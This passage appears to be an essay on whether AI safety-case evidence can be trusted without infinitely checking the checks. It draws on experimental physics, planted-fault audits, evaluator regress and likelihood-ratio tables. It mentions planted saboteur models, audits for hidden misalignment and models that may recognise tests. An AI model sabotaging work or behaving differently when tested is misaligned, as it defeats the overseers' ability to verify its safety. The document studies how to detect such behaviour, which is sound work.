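- A: things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: the two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

The Tortoise refuses to accept the conclusion, Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept a further premise, C, "if A and B are true, Z must be true". The Tortoise accepts C but still refuses Z. It now wants another premise, "if A and B and C are true, Z must be true", and months later Achilles is still writing down premises.

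A stubborn reviewer could do the same to a safety case. The reviewer could accept the side-claim "if these sub-claims hold, so does the conclusion" and then demand a second side-claim, that the sub-claims and the first side-claim together are enough to establish the conclusion.

The usual reply to the Tortoise is that people use rules of inference to draw conclusions from premises, so it is a mistake to treat a rule as another premise. Someone who accepts "A" and "if A, then Z" but refuses Z has all the premises they need and has failed to draw the inference. One side-claim per step is therefore enough, and developers don't need evidence that elementary logic works.

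This reply doesn't help with S₁. "This test would have exposed an unsafe model" is a factual claim that may be false, so a reviewer who accepts that the test came out clean may still have good reason to doubt that the model is safe.

### Air-pumps and gravity waves

Experimental scientists have faced the factual regress for centuries. In the early 1660s the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens built an air-pump based on Robert Boyle's design. When he pumped the air out of a vessel, a column of ordinary water inside it fell, but a column of water with its dissolved air removed stayed up. Boyd (2021), in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, recounts that Huygens came to treat this effect as the mark of a good pump, while Boyle took it as a sign that Huygens's pump had left air behind. They could not tell whether the pump worked by looking at the water, because they disagreed about what the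 water should do in a good pump.

The sociologist Harry Collins calls this problem the experimenters' regress. A correct result is one that comes from a good instrument, and a good instrument is one that gives correct results. His main example is the search for gravitational waves, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) discusses. The physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting the waves, but six other experiments failed to find them. Nobody had a known source of gravitational waves to test the detectors with. Collins concluded that reasoned judgement of the evidence could not settle the dispute, and that scientists ended it through a negotiation shaped by their careers and interests.

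Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian of physics, replies that Weber's critics had calibrated their detectors. They put in acoustic pulses of known energy, which their method of analysis could detect and Weber's could not. Weber preferred his own method because he worried that theirs would miss real waves, so the critics also applied his method to their data, and still found no waves. Weber had also made a programming error that created false coincidences between two detectors, and had reported coincidences between recordings made four hours apart. Franklin thinks that physicists rejected Weber's result for good reasons, although they followed no formal rule.

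Collins objects that an acoustic pulse is only a stand-in for a gravitational wave. Calibrating a voltmeter with known voltages takes almost no assumptions, because the unknown voltage will act on the meter in the same way. Calibrating for a new phenomenon requires the much larger assumption that the stand-in behaves like the real thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* record Franklin's view that the gravitational-wave case is "not at all typical" of physics for this reason. In a 2016 joint publication, Collins accepted that checks like Franklin's are necessary but denied that they are sufficient in deep disputes.

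A developer whose audit finds nothing is in a similar position to Weber's critics, and a planted fault serves the same purpose as the acoustic pulse. Franklin's argument is therefore a good defence of planting faults. But audits for hidden misalignment resemble the untypical case more than the voltmeter, because nobody has a set of natural, well-hidden faults to compare with the planted ones.

Physicists first detected gravitational waves in 2015, and the waves were far too weak for any of the early detectors to register. Calibration had given the critics good evidence against waves as strong as Weber had reported, but not against all gravitational waves. Similarly, if an audit catches a planted fault but finds none in the new model, it supports the claim that the new model has no fault as conspicuous as the planted one.

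Boyle had complained that, without a gauge, nobody knew how much air remained in the pump, and had suggested that it might be enough to hold up "3 or 4 foot" of water. Boyd reports that Nauenberg repeated the experiments with a modern pump and in 2015 estimated that the old pumps left more than 0.15 atmospheres of pressure. That is enough to support about five feet of water, so Boyle was probably right. A pressure gauge would have broken the circle because people could have tested the gauge without first agreeing about the water.

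### Evaluators who cannot certify themselves

Mahran finds a regress in checking evaluators. An evaluator's verdicts cannot reflect differences it misses, so showing that it notices enough would require a sharper evaluator, which would need the same check. The chain need not be infinite, because with finitely many possible inputs there is a sharpest possible evaluator. But nothing establishes that any actual person or model is that sharp.

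An evaluator cannot solve this by examining itself. If two inputs look identical to it, it has no difference to report. A party that misses a distinction can sometimes learn that its supervisor sees one, because the supervisor responds differently to inputs that look the same to that party. But it cannot tell whether the supervisor's answers about the distinction are correct. People have this problem when they ask a model to check work they don't understand.

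Mahran's argument seems right about certifying an evaluator in general, but a developer can certify one for a limited purpose. Someone without X-ray vision can test another person's claim to have it by hiding a coin under one of three cups. Similarly, a developer who plants a fault knows where it is, and so can test an auditor far more perceptive than the developer. In Mahran's terms, the developer's record of what it planted is a further source of information that the auditor does not control. The method works only for faults that somebody knows how to plant, so the regress remains for other faults.

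Developers can also improve an evaluation without finding a better evaluator. A judge who reads only final answers and one who reads only the reasoning can together distinguish solutions that one of them alone would confuse. Mahran proves that adding an evaluator increases what a group can tell apart only if the new one can distinguish two inputs that the group could not, so adding a second copy of the same judge doesn't help.

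Researchers increasingly use AI models to check other AI evaluators. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, counts 318 papers on self-evaluation, 82 percent of them posted in 2026, and describes work in which AI models evaluate other AI models that act as judges. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) considers how to evaluate an evaluator "when no ground truth exists". An AI agent inspects the code and plans of two evaluation systems and decides which is better on each of five dimensions. The researchers also count how often an evaluation program runs without errors and produces a meaningful result on its first attempt.

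Under a test proposed by Romanchuk and Bondar, a step strengthens a justification only if it adds new observations or an externally validated rule of inference. Whether a program runs is an observation, but an agent's preference for one evaluation system over another is not. If ten unvalidated judges are stacked so that each checks the one below, they add no observations to those available to the first judge.

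### Accepted methods and default assumptions

Toulmin thought that if people demanded backing for every warrant, no argument could begin. A court deciding whether Harry is a British subject may look up the nationality laws, but it does not ask for proof that laws exist. Kane similarly lets testers rely on plausible assumptions until someone gives a reason to doubt them, so that they can concentrate on the questionable ones. McGeorge and Glomsrud advise engineers to argue only that an established method suits the circumstances, without defending the method itself.

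This is a sensible way to treat the rule of three, since the developer can rely on proven theorems of probability and only has to show that its requests were independent. But few methods in AI evaluation are as well established, and some of the assumptions that seemed safest have failed. Anthropic's first scan for cybersecurity incidents missed a set of transcripts, and the company had overlooked its human feedback platforms when it rated the risk from its models. These mistakes were gaps in coverage that people could have found by checking a list, and had nothing to do with deceptive models.

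People tend to question their default assumptions when a result surprises them. Boyd describes how researchers on OPERA, a particle-physics experiment, took their results to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. The result would have overturned much of physics, and they eventually traced it to a disconnected cable. A clean result on a safety test seldom surprises the people who built the model, so a fault in the test could go unnoticed.

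Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas made the opposite mistake when they measured a magnetic property of the electron. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they stopped looking for errors when they got 1, the value their theory predicted. Other physicists repeated the measurement many times and agreed on a different value, about 2. Default assumptions are safer when someone who wants the result to be wrong has examined them.

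### Correcting a test over time

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists developed reliable thermometers without already having one. To test whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, a scientist seems to need an accurate thermometer. Scientists started with their sensations of hot and cold, built instruments that roughly agreed with them, and later used the instruments to correct the sensations.

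In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature, by checking whether instruments of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, whereas air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. Two thermometers that disagree cannot both be right, so Regnault had a reason to distrust mercury thermometers. The air thermometers had passed a test they could have failed, though their agreement did not prove that they were accurate.

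Boyd adopts Chang's general answer that scientists stop the regress by making tentative assumptions, then revising them if the results don't fit them. Even a standard that is correct by definition can come into doubt. From 1889 to 2019, a kilogram was defined as the mass of one metal cylinder in Paris. Metrologists compared it with other cylinders, found that their masses had diverged, and came to suspect that the official kilogram had changed too.

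AI developers can use this approach for common kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI compared its forecasts with what happened after release, and found that its simulated tools differed from the real ones. The approach doesn't work for catastrophes, because the first correction would come too late. Water also kept boiling at the same temperature while thermometer makers improved their instruments, but an evaluator may spend months correcting a test for one model and then have to use it on another that behaves differently.

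Making two checks agree does not necessarily improve either one. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) considers AI agents that assess whether their own conclusions are justified. An agent trained to make its conclusions and self-assessments always agree could do so by reasoning better, or by learning to approve whatever it already believes. A developer that adjusts a monitor until it matches an audit takes the same risk, since the monitor may learn to miss the same problems as the audit.

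A checker with a good overall record can also be wrong most of the times it rejects a conclusion. In an invented example, an agent reports 1,000 security flaws in some software, and 960 of the reports are correct. A checker rejects 30 of the 40 false reports, but also 60 of the correct ones. It has judged 93 percent of the reports correctly, yet two thirds of the reports it rejected were correct. Agolli recommends treating such a rejection as a reason to investigate further, without deciding in advance to drop the original conclusion.

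### Agreement between different methods

The philosopher Ian Hacking gave another reason for trusting instruments that nobody can fully certify. Biologists see the same pattern of dots in cells through ordinary, fluorescence and electron microscopes, which work in different ways and have different faults. Hacking argued that it would be a preposterous coincidence if they all produced the same false pattern.

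This argument is much weaker when none of the methods finds anything. Two faulty microscopes are unlikely to produce the same detailed false pattern, but many kinds of broken detector report nothing. Suppose a model could have any of 14 faults, as in AuditBench. Two useless tools that each name a fault at random will agree one time in 14, while two that always report no fault will agree every time.

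The argument is stronger if the methods have also agreed about faulty models. If a behavioural audit and an examination of a model's internal activity repeatedly find the same planted faults, both must be detecting something real. Their agreement that a model is clean is then stronger evidence, provided that natural faults are about as easy to detect as planted ones.

### The second level in numbers

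The trilemma treats a claim as either justified or not, but support can also come in degrees. A developer who assigns probabilities can calculate how much a doubt about a check weakens the evidence. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is (1 − s) + sΛ, where s is the probability that the test is valid and Λ is the ratio for a valid test, here set to 0.01.

Suppose the developer runs a control, for example by testing a model with a planted fault, and the test detects the fault. If the control is sound, this success makes the test 99 percent likely to be valid. If the control is unsound, the success means nothing and leaves the probability at 50 percent. Write q for the probability that the control is sound. Then

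s = 0.99q + 0.5(1 − q)

| Probability that the control is sound (q) | Probability that the test is valid (s) | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Reduction in the odds that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.505 | 2-fold |
| 90% | 94.1% | 0.068 | 15-fold |
| 95% | 96.6% | 0.044 | 23-fold |
| 100% | 99% | 0.020 | 50-fold |

Checking the control is worthwhile here because raising confidence in it from 90 to 95 percent makes the clean result about one and a half times as informative, without further testing of the new model.

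The developer could check the control in the same way, then check that check, and so on. If the same two figures apply at every level, a sound check makes the item below it 99 percent likely to be sound, and an unsound check leaves that probability at 50 percent. The next table compares the two extreme possibilities for the last check in the chain.

| Levels of checking | Reduction in the odds if the last check is certainly unsound | Reduction if it is certainly sound |
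|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 50-fold |
| 2 | 4-fold | 40-fold |
| 3 | 7-fold | 37-fold |
| 5 | 18-fold | 35-fold |
| 10 | 33-fold | 34-fold |

After ten levels, it hardly matters whether the last check works. Each level passes on only 49 percent of any change in the one above, so the effect of a doubt shrinks towards zero the further up the chain it is, and an endless chain would still give a definite answer of 34-fold. David Atkinson and Jeanne Peijnenburg develop the general argument in *Fading Foundations* (2017) that an infinite regress of probable support need not leave a claim unsupported.

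The calculation assumes the figures of 99 and 50 percent, and a sceptic can ask for evidence of those too. Some mistakes in them continue to affect the result. If a sound control actually makes the test only 90 percent likely to be valid, then even a perfect control reduces the odds about ninefold instead of 50-fold. The developer should therefore put most effort into the estimates for the first control, because the same mistake further up the chain affects the result less.

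Doubts also fail to fade when every level depends on the same assumption. For example, all the planted faults might be easier to notice than natural ones, or the new model might recognise every kind of test. If there is a probability w that a shared flaw makes the whole chain worthless, the likelihood ratio becomes

w + (1 − w) × (ratio without the shared flaw)

With w at 5 percent, even a perfect control gives a ratio of 0.069. That is about as bad as having no shared flaw but a 10 percent chance that the control is unsound. Adding more levels can never lower the odds more than 20-fold. To lower them further, the developer needs evidence unaffected by the shared flaw, such as a record of what it removed from the training data.

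### When to stop looking for doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby propose a rule for when someone writing a safety case may stop checking it. The writer must have dealt with every identified doubt, and no credible doubt may remain that would change the conclusion. Smaller doubts can remain if the writer has examined and consciously accepted them. Read literally, the rule is too strict, because they say a case fails it whenever there may be doubts nobody knows about, which is always possible. In practice, the rule requires a thorough search for doubts, and the claim that the search was thorough is another support claim.

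One of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples shows how answering doubts can create more. An engineer uses a report of successful random tests to claim that a system rarely fails. Reviewers question whether the statistical theory applies and whether the test results were judged correctly. The engineer responds with a Bayesian network, which combines the probabilities of these problems. But the network needs figures from experts, so reviewers can doubt whether the figures are accurate and whether the experts would give the same ones again. The engineer also adds a placeholder for "other doubts". Bloomfield and Rushby call the doubts about the experts' figures "formidable", and say that experts can seldom supply all the probabilities such a network needs.

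They suggest that the author could claim less instead of adding another layer. Engineers who are 90 percent confident that a system meets a demanding safety level may, with some extra modelling, be 99 percent confident that it meets the level below. They can then make a conservative assumption about the remaining 1 percent. If they assume the worst, the chain still ends at an unsupported assumption, but if that assumption is wrong, the system is safer than they claimed.

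A developer can make "would change the conclusion" more precise with Kaur's threshold τ, the highest likelihood ratio at which releasing the model has the lower expected cost. With a single control and the figures above:

- If τ is 0.1, the evidence is sufficient as long as the control is at least 83 percent likely to be sound.
- If τ is 0.05, the control must be about 94 percent likely to be sound, so a developer at 90 percent needs better evidence about it.
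- If τ is 0.01, even a perfect control is insufficient. The developer needs a better test, and further checks on the control would be a waste of effort.

A developer that has met the threshold may still have reason to run another check. Suppose the loss from an unsafe release is 100 times the loss from needlessly delaying a safe model, and the odds that the model was unsafe were one to ten before the test. The threshold τ is then 0.1, and a control that is 90 percent likely to be sound meets it. But if a further check showed that the control was unsound, the developer should delay. With these figures, a check that settled whether the control was sound would be worth running if it cost less than about 40 percent of the loss from a needless delay. The developer should stop checking when the next check would cost more than the losses it is expected to prevent.

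Boyle similarly advised experimenters in the seventeenth century to repeat with care those experiments "upon which you mean to build considerable Superstructures".

### Should developers test every support claim?

The best argument for requiring an empirical test of every support claim is that informed people have often been wrong about which claims were safe to assume. Biologists and forecasters expected language models to more than double novices' success in the laboratory, and a randomised trial found no significant difference. Anthropic's automated audit recorded clear sabotage by two planted saboteurs but left it out of the final report. Either problem would have been hard to discover by reasoning alone. Developers also benefit from a favourable result, so they have a reason to decide that an awkward assumption is too obvious to need testing.

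The requirement would take less work than the number of claims suggests, because one experiment can test several claims together. Planting a saboteur checks whether the test gives it an opportunity to misbehave, whether the scorer detects the misbehavior, and whether the warning reaches the person who makes the decision. The audit misses the saboteur if any of these fails, so catching it gives the developer some evidence for all three.

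But nobody could meet the requirement if it were taken literally, because every test depends on another support claim. Limiting it to the first level would still leave claims that nobody knows how to test. No experiment can show that a list of threats is complete, or that executives would withdraw a profitable product in a real emergency. A strict rule would encourage developers to leave such claims out of the written argument. It would also encourage token tests, such as running an audit on three planted saboteurs, which is too few to show how often the audit works.

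These objections rule out testing everything, but not a narrower rule. Developers could write down every support claim they rely on, and test each one that an affordable experiment could disprove and that would reverse the release decision if it were false. They would give each remaining claim a probability that an opponent of the release could accept. If that opponent thinks a test is only 50 percent likely to be valid, a clean result can at most halve the odds that the model is unsafe, whether the test has 520 requests or a million.
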